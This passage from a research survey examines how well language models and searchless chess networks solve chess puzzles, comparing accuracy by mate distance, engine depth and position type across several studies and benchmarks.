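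Claude Sonnet 4.5 missed 21 of the 25 mate-in-one puzzles, although the mating move was in the list it received. A mate in one requires looking only one ply ahead, so a limited horizon cannot explain these errors. The model must have failed to work out what a single move does to the board, such as which squares it takes away from the king. This weakness would also hurt it on longer mates, so a low score on those would be poor evidence of a limited horizon unless the model also did well on mates in one. Of the existing models in the table, only GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro come close to meeting that condition.

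Even for those two, scoring 96% or 84% on the first move of a mate in two does not prove that they calculated three plies, because trying checks first is enough to find some of the answers.

Tang and colleagues also sorted 400 other puzzles into four difficulty levels, and accuracy fell steeply as difficulty rose. GPT-5 found 95% of first moves at the beginner level, 84% at intermediate, 54% at advanced and 31% at expert. Gemini 3 Pro fell from 88% to 44%. These scores count only the first move, so errors compounding over several moves cannot explain the fall. Long solutions may not explain it either. Tang and colleagues follow the test protocol of ChessQA, which admits only lines of under six plies. If they kept that limit, no solution was longer than three moves.

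Accuracy also varied with the type of tactic. GPT-5 scored lowest on defensive moves and trapped pieces, at 68% each, and on zugzwang, at 72%. In a trapped-piece puzzle, the solver attacks a piece that has no safe square. In zugzwang, any move the opponent makes worsens the opponent's position. The key move in both often captures nothing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved none of the 25 trapped-piece puzzles, and C1-4B solved one. With 25 puzzles per theme, small differences between themes mean little, but C1-4B found 16 mates in one, and the gap between that and its single trapped-piece answer is too large to be chance.

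C1-4B began as a general model that could solve almost no puzzles. Tang and colleagues computed the principal variation of about 40,000 training puzzles with Stockfish at depth 24. Gemini 3 Flash then wrote a short explanation of each solution as if it were finding the answer itself. After training on these texts, the model found 56% of mates in one and 40% of mates in two. A second stage of training rewarded the correct first move regardless of the explanation, and raised these scores to 64% and 56%.

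That second stage helped most on easy puzzles. Accuracy rose from 51% to 65% at the beginner level but fell from 26% to 22% at the expert level, a difference of four puzzles. Tang and colleagues suspect that the written explanations of hard puzzles do not capture why the solutions work. If so, the model had learned to name good moves and describe simple tactics, but had few sound examples of long calculation to learn from. Its training set included mates in three, four and five moves, but the test themes stop at mate in two, so the results do not show whether it learned anything from the longer mates.

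### Mates in three to eight

In an older study that covers the distances Tang and colleagues left out, *Can Large Language Models Play Games?* (2024), Guo, Liu and colleagues tested mates in three to eight moves. They used the 100 highest-rated Lichess puzzles at each distance and skipped mates in one and two because they considered them too simple.

The study compared GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a text-completion model from OpenAI, with Monte Carlo tree search, which tries many continuations and concentrates on those that have turned out well. Each trial is called a simulation. On its own, the language model gave 20 answers for each position and played the most frequent legal one. The study also tested a combined method, in which the tree search considered only moves that the language model had proposed. The last row of the table, which is not from the study, shows the scores of a constant-skill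 model that has a 55% chance of finding each move.

| Solved (%) by mate in | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 10 | 15 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Tree search, 50 simulations | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tree search, 10,000 simulations | 33 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Language model with tree search, 50 simulations | 74 | 67 | 19 | 24 | 37 | 43 |
| Fixed 55% chance per move (calculated) | 17 | 9 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

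The constant-skill model predicts nearly the same decline as the first row shows. It would solve 36 of the 600 puzzles, and GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct solved 35. The two rows differ most at three and four moves, but with 100 puzzles at each distance, the differences are not clearly larger than chance would produce. The fall from 10% to zero is therefore not evidence that GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct runs out of look-ahead at about five or six moves. The close match doesn't prove that its skill was constant either, since a mixture of easy and hard puzzles, or skill that declined slowly with depth, could fit as well.

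For comparison, the accuracy of tree search without the language model fell more steeply as mate distance increased. With 10,000 simulations, it was more accurate than the language model at mate in three but solved only 2% of mates in five and none of the longer ones. A search with limited computation behaves this way when it has to consider every legal move.

The combined method is the most revealing. It solved 74% of mates in three with 50 simulations, while the language model alone solved 10%. Since the search could choose only from the model's proposals, a mating line must have been among them, move after move, in every puzzle it solved. The language model often had the right move on its list but preferred another. Its own score therefore understates how many good moves it could suggest, and what it lacked was a way to check them. (The search also restricted the opponent to replies that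 the model proposed, so it could overlook a defense.)

The combined method also did better on mates in eight than on mates in five, with 43% against 19%. Greater depth can hardly have made the puzzles easier, so a likely explanation is that Guo and colleagues chose the 100 highest-rated puzzles at each distance. Lichess has far more mates in three than mates in eight, so the top 100 mates in three are more extreme cases, and the top 100 mates in eight are closer to average. Ratings in this test therefore probably fell as distance increased. This would reverse the usual confound, and accuracy in the first row might have dropped even faster if the ratings had been equal. Long mates may also consist of checks to which the opponent has only one or two replies, which would keep the search small.

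Later models do much better on puzzles, though the improvement has been uneven. Liu and colleagues tested models on 1,008 Lichess puzzles, counting a puzzle as solved only if the whole line was correct. GPT-4.1 solved 7.2%, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 14.0%, and o3, an OpenAI model that reasons before answering, solved 55.6%. For comparison, choosing legal moves at random solved 0.7%, and Maia-1100, a chess network trained to play like an amateur, solved 74.6%. GPT-5 found the first move in 24 of the 25 mates in two that Tang and colleagues used.

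None of these tests reuses the 600 long mates, and they score answers in different ways. They show that the best recent models reliably solve mates that Guo and colleagues considered too simple to include, while several other models do not. It is still unknown how well GPT-5 or its successors would do on a mate in six. Repeating the 2024 test with first-move scores and puzzles of equal rating would take few resources and fill the largest gap in the evidence on mate distance.

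### New positions

All the puzzles discussed so far come from Lichess's public database, so some of them may have been in models' training data. Epoch AI's benchmark *Chess Puzzles* (2025) avoids this by using 100 positions that appear nowhere else. Epoch's program plays the first six moves for each side at random, and Stockfish then continues the game at a randomly chosen strength. Full-strength Stockfish searches the game for positions with a single best move that the weaker version missed.

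The program discards positions where the best move captures an undefended piece or a piece worth more than the one capturing it. This removes many positions that a model could solve at once by applying the rule of mate, capture or check. Models receive only the FEN, without a list of legal moves, and may write up to a million tokens before they submit one move. The score covers only this first move, under conditions that favor long written calculation.

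When Epoch released the benchmark in December 2025, the best model scored below 40%. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol ranked first among 55 models with 64.0%, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026), a newsletter that collects benchmark results. That score comes from version 1 of the benchmark. Epoch released version 2 on October 14, 2026, and reran every model it could. Epoch describes the new scores as broadly similar to the old ones but not exactly comparable, so 64% is a good guide only to the level of mid-2026.

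The main change in version 2 is how it handles missing answers. Generality Labs, an independent auditor of benchmarks, found that several configurations of Claude often used up their token budget in version 1 without submitting a move. Because of these missing answers, accuracy on deep puzzles can understate a model's chess ability. Version 2 prompts a model to continue when it reaches its own output limit, and requires an immediate move if the whole budget runs out.

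Five human players each tried 20 of the positions. The best two, rated 2400 and 2035, found 75% of the answers, and the other three found between 40% and 50%. The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol is loose because the samples are small. A score of 15 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate between about 51% and 91%, and GPT-5.6 Sol's 64 out of 100 is compatible with a true rate between about 54% and 73%. The players' sample was also harder, and the models scored an average of 5.4 points lower on it than on the full set. The best model of July 2026 seems to have been at the level of a strong club player who has a few minutes per position, and possibly below the best two players in this group.

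Epoch's positions have no depth labels. Some of the best moves may win by force after several moves, while others may be the only defense or the only way to keep a small advantage. The rise from under 40% to 64% could therefore mean that models now look further ahead or that they judge positions a move or two away better. Researchers could add depth labels by running Stockfish at increasing depths, but they would need many more positions. The generator yields about one usable position per five games, so 10,000 simulated games would supply about 2,000 puzzles. If these fell evenly into five depth groups, each would have about 400 puzzles, enough to detect a ten-point drop in accuracy, which requires roughly 370. But Stockfish finds more than three quarters of the answers to Lichess puzzles at depth 1, so the deeper groups would probably fill far more slowly.

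## Deep puzzles solved by networks that do not search

The strongest models in the tests above wrote thousands of tokens before moving. Other networks answer immediately, and some still solve most mates in four without a search program. Several of these networks are not language models, so their scores show what one or a few forward passes can achieve, not how GPT-5 or Claude would perform under the same restriction.

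### A searchless transformer from 2024

An early example is the 270-million-parameter network that Ruoss and colleagues trained on positions from 10 million human games. It uses the transformer design of a language model but is not one, because it outputs only an estimate of the winning chances for a given position and legal move. Stockfish supplied about 15 billion such estimates as training data. To choose a move, a program runs the network once for each legal move and plays the move with the highest estimate.

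The network reached 95.4% whole-line accuracy on 10,000 Lichess puzzles. AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught chess program, reached 95.6% with a tree search of 400 simulations. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, the only language model in the comparison, solved 66.5% when given the moves of the game. It did far worse on the long mates of Guo and colleagues, but the two sets of puzzles differ. Guo and colleagues used the highest-rated puzzles at each mate distance, while the Lichess puzzles here cover a wide range of ratings.

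Ruoss and colleagues sorted their results by puzzle rating, so the results don't show how accuracy changed with depth. They also labeled every forced mate in the training data as a 100% chance of winning, so the labels didn't distinguish short mates from long ones. In a game against a human, a smaller version of the network had a mate in three but played a move that mated in five.

Methods described as "without search" can also differ in how much computation they use. Leela Chess Zero is an open-source engine whose network normally guides a tree search. When Ruoss and colleagues played the move that the network proposed directly, it solved 88.6% of the puzzles. When they instead used the network only to evaluate the position after each legal move and chose a move from those evaluations, which is a one-ply search, it solved 95.9%.

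The number of layers also affects accuracy. Layers run one after another, so more of them could allow a longer calculation. Ruoss and colleagues compared small networks with equal numbers of parameters. The network with two layers solved 54.7% of puzzles and the one with four solved 40.5%, while those with 8, 16 and 32 layers each solved about 80%. A network might need the extra layers to calculate step by step, but it might also need them to recognize complicated patterns.

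### KinGPT and ChessGPT on short mates

*Generalization or Memorization?* examines how much chess knowledge a language model needs to solve short mates. Its model, KinGPT, has 25 million parameters and reads and writes one character at a time. It is built as a language model, but its training text contains only positions and their best moves. Its answers average ten tokens, enough for a move but not for a line of analysis.

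Of the study's three variants, Woodpecker learned from 13.3 million puzzle positions, Beaver from 54,681 positions in games that Stockfish played against weakened versions of itself, and Chimera from both sets. ChessGPT-Base, an older language model with 3 billion parameters, learned from games, puzzles and writing about chess. The test consisted of 100 mates in one, 100 in two and 100 in three, which together contain 600 positions to solve.

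| Model | Whole-line accuracy (%) | Position-wide accuracy (%) | Legal answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KinGPT-Chimera | 74.5 | 84.6 | 99.5 |
| KinGPT-Woodpecker | 71.9 | 81.7 | 98.5 |
| ChessGPT-Base | 16.1 | 27.9 | 83.7 |
| KinGPT-Beaver | 2.1 | 2.2 | 28.3 |

The accuracies are midpoints of 99% confidence intervals, which are slightly closer to 50% than the raw scores. These midpoints imply that Chimera solved 225 of the 300 puzzles and ChessGPT-Base solved 46. ChessGPT-Base scored 16.7% when given the number of moves to mate, almost no better than without it. With up to ten attempts at each position, it scored 38.6%. Like GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct in the tree-search experiment, it often had the right move among its candidates but did not rank it first.

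The study does not break down whole-line accuracy by mate distance, but it does report Chimera's first-move accuracy on a separate sample of 100 puzzles per theme. The published figures are 84.7% for mate in one and 82.8% for mate in two, which correspond to raw scores of 87 and 85. A two-point difference between samples of this size could easily be due to chance.

The pooled scores do not show how accurate Chimera was at mate in three. If it found 85% of moves at every distance from mate, with independent errors, it would solve 73% of the puzzles. It would also solve 73%, and still find 85% of moves across all positions, if its accuracy fell from 94% with one move to go to 84% with two and 60% with three. Chimera actually solved 75%, which is close to the result in both cases.

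The test puzzles come from the same database as nearly all the training data. The study withheld 1,000 puzzles from each theme and removed exact repeats of the test positions from training, but near-copies could remain. Razlighi and colleagues found that near-copies helped an image model, included for comparison, only moderately. It was right on 61.9% of puzzles when the nearest training position differed on at most four squares and on 50.4% when it differed on 13 to 16. Copying the move from the nearest position became almost useless over the same range. KinGPT may also depend only moderately on near-copies, but checking this would require breaking down its results in the same way.

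Beaver, a similar model trained on different data, found the right move in only 10 of the 600 positions. About 6% of its legal answers were right, close to the rate for random legal moves on Lichess puzzles. The study tentatively suggests that training on best moves from games does not easily produce puzzle skill. But Woodpecker trained on about 240 times as many positions as Beaver, so the amount of data may matter more than the kind. A 9-million-parameter network from Ruoss and colleagues, which also had far more positions to learn from than Beaver, learned to predict Stockfish's best moves in ordinary games and solved 65.7% of puzzles.

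*Generalization or Memorization?* attributes the scores of chess-trained language models largely to pattern matching. Its evidence supports only the narrower conclusion that a high score on short mates doesn't require broad chess knowledge or an ability to explain moves. A small network could still learn from millions of examples to calculate a few plies internally. The experiments compare answers, so they cannot distinguish this kind of calculation from the use of a large store of patterns.

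### Accuracy by engine depth label

The most detailed figures on depth come from the image and video models of Razlighi and colleagues. These are not language models and are included only for comparison. They turn random noise into a picture over several steps. The figures below use the picture after one step, which the researchers found more accurate for choosing a move than running all the steps. The last row is calculated from the others.

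| First-move accuracy (%) by engine depth label | 1 | 2–3 | 4–5 | 6–9 | 10–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of puzzles | 7,748 | 1,246 | 537 | 317 | 145 |
| Video model | 69.2 | 47.5 | 44.1 | 41.0 | 44.8 |
| Image model | 67.8 | 48.0 | 41.5 | 37.9 | 39.3 |
| One-ply rule (mate, capture or check) | 42.3 | 23.4 | 23.6 | 18.9 | 24.1 |
| Most common move in 16 similar training positions | 29.2 | 19.4 | 20.3 | 18.9 | 15.9 |
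| Video model's lead over the one-ply rule | 26.9 | 24.1 | 20.5 | 22.1 | 20.7 |

The video model's accuracy falls 22 points once Stockfish needs more than its shallowest search, then stays in the forties through depth 30. The one-ply rule's accuracy falls by 19 there, so much of the initial drop probably comes from first moves that look less obvious. The video model beats the rule by more than 20 points at every depth.

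The curve is only roughly flat. The deepest group has 145 puzzles, so the video model's score there has a margin of error of about eight points, which could hide a moderate decline. The image model's fall from 48.0% at depths 2 to 3 to 37.9% at depths 6 to 9 is larger than chance would explain, but the deeper puzzles also have higher ratings. Among puzzles in the same rating band, the gap between those labeled depth 6 or more and the rest was only 2.4 points for the video model and 8.3 for the image model.

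The same models' accuracy follows a different pattern when puzzles are grouped by mate length. The video model found the first move in 92.4% of mates in one, 87.2% of mates in two and 76.7% of mates in three. Both models scored 64.4% on mates in four or more, but that group has only 90 puzzles and a margin of error of about ten points. Both scored lower still, about 57%, on puzzles that don't end in mate.

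Accuracy levels off as the engine depth label rises but keeps falling as mates get longer, perhaps because the two measures sort puzzles differently. A depth label of 2 or more excludes every puzzle whose answer Stockfish picks at once, so the deeper groups contain few easy first moves. Groups based on mate length can still include them. If short mates have more of these easy moves than long ones, that difference alone would make accuracy fall with mate length.

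The models often find sacrifices, so they do more than pick attractive captures. In 699 of the test puzzles, the solver's first move gives up material. The video model found 52.6% of these moves and the image model found 48.2%, while neither the one-ply rule nor copying from similar training positions found more than 26.6%. The models must have learned something about when giving up material works, though they could have learned it as a set of typical sacrifices.

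The image model's first-move accuracy fell from 62.5% to 56.0% when it used 20 steps of computation to choose a move instead of one. If the extra steps worked like a search, accuracy should rise with them, particularly on hard puzzles. Tripling the number of training puzzles, by contrast, raised the 20-step accuracy of a model trained only to find the best move from 39.9% to 56.0%.

Training on future moves also helped the video model, although it did not use the continuation it drew to choose a move. A version that learned to draw the whole line found 41.7% of first moves, compared with 33.7% for one that learned to draw only the first move. The gain was largest on one-move puzzles, at 14.7 points, and was about six points on puzzles of three or more moves. When Razlighi and colleagues replaced the opponent's drawn reply with either a strong or a weak one, the model's first move differed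 between the two in only 0.8% of puzzles.

Qwen3-8B, the language model in the same study, answered without written reasoning. It found 40.9% of first moves overall and 41.4% in the puzzles that Lichess tags as sacrifices, where the one-ply rule found 26.8%. A language model can therefore find many moves whose benefit comes later without writing out a line of play. With three million training puzzles instead of one million, Qwen3-8B's overall accuracy rose to 52.0%. Razlighi and colleagues did not break its scores down by depth label, so it is unknown whether its accuracy also levels off as depth increases.

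### Leela's network on mates in one to five

Two studies tested BT4, a more recent Leela network, on Lichess mate puzzles. BT4 is a chess engine's network, not a language model. Both studies switched off the search and played the move the network rated highest in a single forward pass. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) counted a puzzle as solved only if every move kept the forced mate. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) studied how the network arrives at its moves.

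| Accuracy by mate in | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miłosz and colleagues, whole line (%) | 99.9 | 98.8 | 92.6 | 77.2 | 58.0 |
| Each of these scores divided by the previous one | – | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Lin and colleagues (%) | 99.6 | 97.0 | 89.0 | 77.6 | 70.7 |

With thousands of puzzles at each distance, chance can't explain the fall in accuracy or the 13-point difference between the studies at mate in five. Accuracy at mate in five therefore depends on how researchers choose and score the puzzles. For example, Miłosz and colleagues kept only mates of exactly five moves, because Lichess's mate-in-five theme also includes longer ones.

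Errors that add up over more moves cannot explain the whole decline either. A model with constant skill would need about 90% accuracy per move to solve 58% of mates in five, but it would then solve only 90% of mates in one and 80% of mates in two, far below BT4's results. The ratio of each solve rate to the previous one falls from 0.99 to 0.75 as the mates get longer, whereas clustered errors would tend to make it rise. Long mates are harder for BT4 for some other reason, which may be their depth, less obvious moves or higher ratings. The decline is gradual, with no sudden drop that would indicate a common depth limit.

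In 71% of the failures, the solution was the network's second choice. Miłosz and colleagues then trained the network further through self-play without search. After about 2,000 training steps, one version solved 81.4% of mates in four, up from 77.2%. In most of the newly solved puzzles, the original network had ranked the solution second or third. The training did not recover any solution that the network had originally given less than about a 5% chance. Some of the errors on long mates therefore came from the final ranking of good candidate moves, so testing only the top move would underestimate what the network had learned.

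A network can also get better at puzzles while getting worse at full games. Miłosz and colleagues trained another copy on puzzles alone, and its accuracy on 100,000 mixed puzzles rose from 93.9% to 96.8%. In 1,000 games against the original, it won 169, drew 101 and lost 730. Training on puzzles may teach a network to play as if every position contained a combination, which would hurt it in ordinary games.

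### Composed problems

Lichess puzzles come from real games, which resemble the games that train chess networks. An informal analysis posted online tested an earlier Leela network on less familiar problems, which composers had invented to be hard to guess. The analysis began with 193,704 problems from the German association for chess composition and kept 54,424 after removing those with unusual rules and checking solutions with Stockfish. Only 1,895 of these had a single winning first move, and 1,274 of those were mates in fewer than ten moves.

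The network found slightly more than half of the first moves, again without search. Overall, it did better on deeper mates. A solver who had to calculate each mate to the end would do worse on deeper ones, so the author took the result as evidence of pattern recognition. Composers of short problems may put more of the surprise into the first move because they have fewer later moves. If so, the first moves of short problems are harder to guess, and the rise in accuracy with depth reflects composers' habits rather than the network's foresight.

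In the same analysis, the network often chose a winning move while estimating that White would probably not win. A person who finds a forced mate becomes confident of winning, however bad the position looked before. The network's average estimate of White's winning chances was about 40% for the mates it solved, regardless of their length, and about 30% for those it missed. Even in solved problems, the estimate fell to nearly zero when White was far enough behind in material.

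One of the researchers who had reported signs of future moves inside Leela's network replied that these problems were probably too hard for it. He suggested that the network often got the first move right by luck, because the move looked natural, and that this was why its winning estimates were low. His group had tried to avoid such cases by discarding every puzzle whose first move a much weaker network also found. A correct answer on the remaining puzzles was better evidence that the stronger network had detected the tactic.

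The analyst had considered such a filter but expected people to object that it selects puzzles that are hard for this type of network. The objection matters when measuring how often a network solves puzzles in general, since the filter lowers that figure. It matters less when testing whether the network ever looks ahead, because that test requires positions where a natural-looking move is not enough, even if they are rare.

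The two sides partly agreed, since the author accepted that look-ahead could contribute to some solutions and the researcher thought it plausible that look-ahead accounted for only a small part of Leela's strength. Neither the rising accuracy nor the low estimates rule out a mixture of look-ahead and other methods. Leela's training also weakens the evidence from the estimates, because its developers train the move choice on the moves that a tree search examined most and the winning estimate on game results. A network could therefore learn to prefer a mating sacrifice, as the search does, before its winning estimate reflects the mate.

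### Why a first-move curve can be flat

On the 462 Lichess puzzles with an engine depth label of 6 or more, the video model found the correct first move in 42.2%, compared with 20.6% for the one-ply rule. Recognition alone could produce such a score. A network that never looks ahead would score 42% if it recognized a typical first move in 41% of deep puzzles and got 95% of those and 5% of the rest right. Its accuracy would be flat from depth 2 to depth 30 as long as the share of recognizable moves didn't change with depth.

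The same curve is evidence against the idea that the network relies mainly on short calculations. If most of the video model's correct answers at depths 2 to 3 came from calculating a few plies, its accuracy at depths 10 to 30 should fall roughly to the level of guessing. It stayed at 44.8%, about 20 points above the one-ply rule. Either the model recognizes many deep first moves from features that the rule does not capture, or a short look ahead is enough to choose them even though fully justifying them takes a much longer calculation. Unlimited foresight would also produce a flat curve, but that is hard to reconcile with the model missing more than half of these moves.

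The engine depth label already filters puzzles somewhat as a weaker network would, because a label of 2 or more means that Stockfish's shallowest search missed the answer. But the one-ply rule still finds about a fifth of the remaining moves. Researchers could remove those puzzles, along with any that a small network such as an early version of KinGPT solves, and plot the curve again. The network in the imagined example would then drop to about 5% at every depth, while a network that calculates a few plies would do well on the shallower puzzles and poorly on the deeper ones.

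Razlighi and colleagues ran a test outside chess in which the board's general appearance gives no help. They trained an image model to place queens on a board so that none attacks another. In each test position, the next row had two possible squares, one that allowed a complete solution and one that led to a dead end after zero, one or two more queens. Every board appeared with its mirror image, so a model that ignored the consequences would score 50%. The model's accuracy was 71.7%, 62.3% and 48.5% for the three distances, so it was guessing when the dead end was two queens away.

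When the model was trained on the same boards with complete solutions as targets, its accuracy rose to 90.4%, 80.2% and 58.7% at the three distances. It still chose its first square from a single picture, but it now did better than chance at all three. The same kind of model can therefore have a flat accuracy curve on chess puzzles and look only a short way ahead, and how far it looks ahead depends partly on what the training examples show.

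## Forcing tactics compared with ordinary positions

Someone solving a chess puzzle knows there is a tactic to find, but an ordinary game position may offer nothing to win and have several equally good quiet moves. If language models struggle mainly with long forced lines, they should do better in ordinary positions than in puzzles. The closest comparison is in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, where Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen gave models the same task on 1,000 tactical puzzles and 1,000 positions from human games.

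The GPT and Gemini models received the FEN without a list of legal moves. They were instructed not to assume that the position was a puzzle, and to give an analysis, a best move and one critical line with best play by both sides. Stockfish then checked the line, searching a million positions at a time.

Bhaskar and colleagues call a move a mistake if it lowers the expected win rate by at least 10% compared with Stockfish's best move. (In an appendix, they describe this threshold as ten percentage points.) Below, a first move is sound if it is not a mistake, and a line is sound if it contains no mistakes. This standard is more lenient than first-move accuracy, which counts only the recorded move as correct. In puzzles, the two standards give nearly the same results because usually only one move works.

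### Two opposite patterns

| Model | Tactics: sound first move (%) | Tactics: sound line (%) | Tactics: line / first move (%) | Ordinary: sound first move (%) | Ordinary: sound line (%) | Ordinary: line / first move (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.5 | 66.9 | 81 | 89.0 | 63.0 | 71 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81.9 | 65.1 | 79 | 86.8 | 61.5 | 71 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 53.5 | 35.6 | 67 | 73.6 | 47.1 | 64 |
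| QUEEN | 91.6 | 68.8 | 75 | 97.1 | 66.6 | 69 |
| C1-4B | 43.2 | – | – | 38.8 | – | – |

The "line / first move" columns, calculated from the published rates, give the share of sound first moves that the model followed with a sound line. QUEEN, the study's own model, combines a Leela network with a small language model, so it serves only as a comparison. It received a shorter prompt without the instruction about puzzles. The study scored C1-4B, the puzzle-trained model of Tang and colleagues, only on first moves.

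First moves were better in ordinary positions for every model except C1-4B, by about five points for Sol and 20 for Luna. The rest of the line was better in tactics. After a sound first move, Sol completed a sound line 79% of the time in tactics and 71% in ordinary positions, and Gemini's gap was slightly larger. Luna's gap of two to three points could be due to chance.

### Why first moves score higher in ordinary positions

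Ordinary positions usually allow more than one good move, while nearly all puzzles have just one. Aimless moves also rarely count as errors under the ten-point threshold, since wasting a turn in a calm position seldom loses that many points.

A simple calculation shows how large this effect could be. Suppose a language model identifies a sound move in some share of positions and picks a legal move at random in the rest. A random move solves about 5% of puzzles, so Sol's 81.9% would mean that it identifies the solution in 81% of them. If Sol identified a sound move equally often in ordinary positions, 31% of the legal moves there would have to be sound for it to reach its 86.8%. That share would have to be 40% for Gemini and 46% for Luna.

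C1-4B's results provide a rough check on these percentages. It found a sound move in only 38.8% of the ordinary positions and lost all 32 of its games in the same study. If it does no worse than choosing at random, at most about 39% of the legal moves are sound. A share of 39% would be enough to explain Sol's gain and nearly all of Gemini's, but not Luna's. This limit is uncertain because illegal answers may have lowered C1-4B's score.

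Uncertain models also tend to play natural moves, such as developing a piece or recapturing, rather than random ones. These moves are usually sound in ordinary positions but often fail in puzzles, which could account for the rest of Luna's gain. The higher first-move scores are therefore weak evidence that models understand quiet positions better than tactics.

The number of best moves matters in other games too. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) tested small language models on a game in which a position with five legal moves counts as having many. The strongest model chose a best move in 86.9% of positions with several equally good moves and in 62.1% of positions with only one best move. These scores include lucky guesses, which are more likely when several answers count as correct.

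C1-4B, the exception, did slightly better on puzzles than on ordinary positions, even though ordinary positions were scored more forgivingly. Its training consisted of puzzle solutions, so it may attempt combinations where none exist. Puzzle training had a similar drawback for the Leela network of Miłosz and colleagues, which improved at puzzles but lost most of its games against the original network.

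### Why lines hold up better in tactics

An obvious explanation is that forced replies are easier to predict. In the Anderssen position, Black has only one legal reply to the first check, so a model that predicts only legal moves will predict it correctly.

But the scoring rule could produce the same gap even if models predicted forced replies no better than others. An expected win rate cannot fall below zero, so once a tactic has left the opponent with, say, a 4% expected win rate, no legal reply can lower it by ten points. If Stockfish checks both sides' moves, as the definition implies, no reply the model then chooses for the opponent can count as a mistake. Only White's three moves in the five-ply Anderssen line can fail the test, whereas either side's moves can fail it in a balanced position.

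This effect could be large. Suppose that lines are equally long in both sets, that the opponent's moves can't go wrong in tactics, and that all other moves are equally reliable. Half as many moves could then go wrong in tactics, so Sol's 71% rate in ordinary positions would imply a rate of 84% in tactics (the square root of 0.71). Its actual rate in tactics is 79%, so on these assumptions its own follow-up moves are less reliable there than in ordinary positions, although the raw rates suggest the reverse. The assumptions are too simple, since some puzzles only save a draw and some ordinary positions are already decided, but they show that the raw gap is a poor measure of calculation.

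Line length could also explain the gap. The prompt lets the model choose the length, and Bhaskar and colleagues do not report average lengths for either set, even in the appendix. If each move after the first had a 94.4% chance of being sound, four further plies would all be sound 79% of the time, and six would all be sound 71% of the time. Sol's whole gap would therefore appear if its tactical lines had four further plies and its ordinary lines had six. The paper prints a tactical line of four plies and an ordinary one of seven, both written by QUEEN, but two examples are too few to establish typical lengths. A puzzle has a natural end, at mate or the win of material, but a model can stop an ordinary line anywhere, and stopping early leaves fewer chances to make a mistake.

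The two patterns are also connected. A sound first move in a puzzle usually means that the model has found the idea. In an ordinary position it may be one of a dozen acceptable moves, so it is weaker evidence of understanding. The follow-up rate in ordinary positions therefore includes more lucky first moves. But even if all of Sol's extra sound first moves were lucky and led to mistakes, the rate would fall only to 75% (65.1 divided by 86.8). The remaining drop to 71% comes from Sol's full-line score, which is 3.6 points lower in ordinary positions. With 1,000 positions in each set, that difference could be due to chance.

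Scores for each ply would help separate these explanations. If forced replies explain the gap, Sol should predict the opponent's moves better in tactics than in ordinary positions, even in positions where a wrong prediction would count as a mistake. If line length explains it, the gap should disappear when all lines stop after the same number of plies.

### First moves without equally good lines

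QUEEN found a sound first move in 91.6% of the puzzles, nine points more than Gemini, but its full-line score was only two points higher than Gemini's. QUEEN's full-line score was 23 points below its first-move score in tactics and more than 30 points below it in ordinary positions. Choosing a strong move and writing out a line that supports it are evidently separable skills.

QUEEN's hybrid design helps explain why. The Leela network processes the position and passes its internal signals to the language model, which writes the analysis. When Bhaskar and colleagues replaced the network in an early version with a full text list of pieces and squares, the rate of sound first moves on the puzzles fell from 73.9% to 9.7%, although the list contained the same information about the board. QUEEN's first moves therefore depend heavily on a network that already plays near-superhuman chess without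 search.

QUEEN's faulty lines probably come from choosing the wrong moves rather than from losing track of the board. Before it learned to write analyses, the model was given sequences of one to eight moves and asked about the resulting positions. It was right 99.97% of the time about where the pieces stood, and 96.07% of the time about things like legal moves, captures and checks. Later training may have weakened its ability to track the board, but the study did not repeat the test on the final model.

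### Judging a position is a different task

ChessQA appears to offer another comparison because it tests both short tactics and position judgment. Across 23 runs of 15 language models, Wen and colleagues found that first-move accuracy on short tactics averaged 17.4%, the lowest of their five categories. GPT-5 with reasoning, the best model overall, scored only 40% on position judgment.

Guessing helps more on the judgment questions than on the tactics questions. The judgment questions offer five evaluations, from −400 to 400 centipawns in steps of 200, so guessing gives 20%. If GPT-5 guessed whenever it did not know the answer, its 40% would mean that it knew a quarter of the answers. In the tactics questions, the model must produce a move of its own, and a guess rarely succeeds.

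The tasks also require different knowledge. To choose a move, a player needs to know which continuation is better, but not how far ahead White is. A model that overrated every position by 200 centipawns would still rank all the moves correctly, but it would get four fifths of the judgment questions wrong. Similarly, the Leela network tested on composed problems often picked the mating move while estimating that White would probably not win. Conversely, a player may be able to tell that White is winning by counting the pieces, but still not know which move to play.

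GPT-5 judged positions poorly even though it wrote more for these questions, using about 14,800 tokens per judgment question compared with 11,700 per tactics question. Wen and colleagues describe judgment as a test of long-term look-ahead, but a wrong answer could equally result from misjudging how many centipawns an open file or a weak king is worth.

One of GPT-5's tactical errors came from misreading the board and had little to do with how far ahead it had to calculate. Black could win by moving a knight to f6, where it would stop White's queen from protecting White's knight on e7. GPT-5 considered this move and looked several plies ahead, but rejected it because it expected White's queen to eventually capture on d8. That capture was impossible because the knight on f6 would block the queen's path.

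Misreading the board lowers scores outside tactics too. When Wen and colleagues added a list of the pieces and their squares to the prompts, accuracy on the whole benchmark rose from 14.5% to 23.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and from 24.1% to 31.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A model that misplaces a piece can fail in any kind of position, so low scores on tactics and judgment may have the same cause.

### Strategy and tactics as explanations

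In an earlier paper, *Explore the Reasoning Capability of LLMs in the Chess Testbed*, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) tried to teach a language model both strategy and tactics. They built MATE, a dataset of one million positions with candidate moves and notes on both, and used it to train LLaMA-3-8B, a small open model, to select the better move. The trained model outperformed the GPT, Claude and Gemini models of the time. The researchers also found that the notes could improve its choices.

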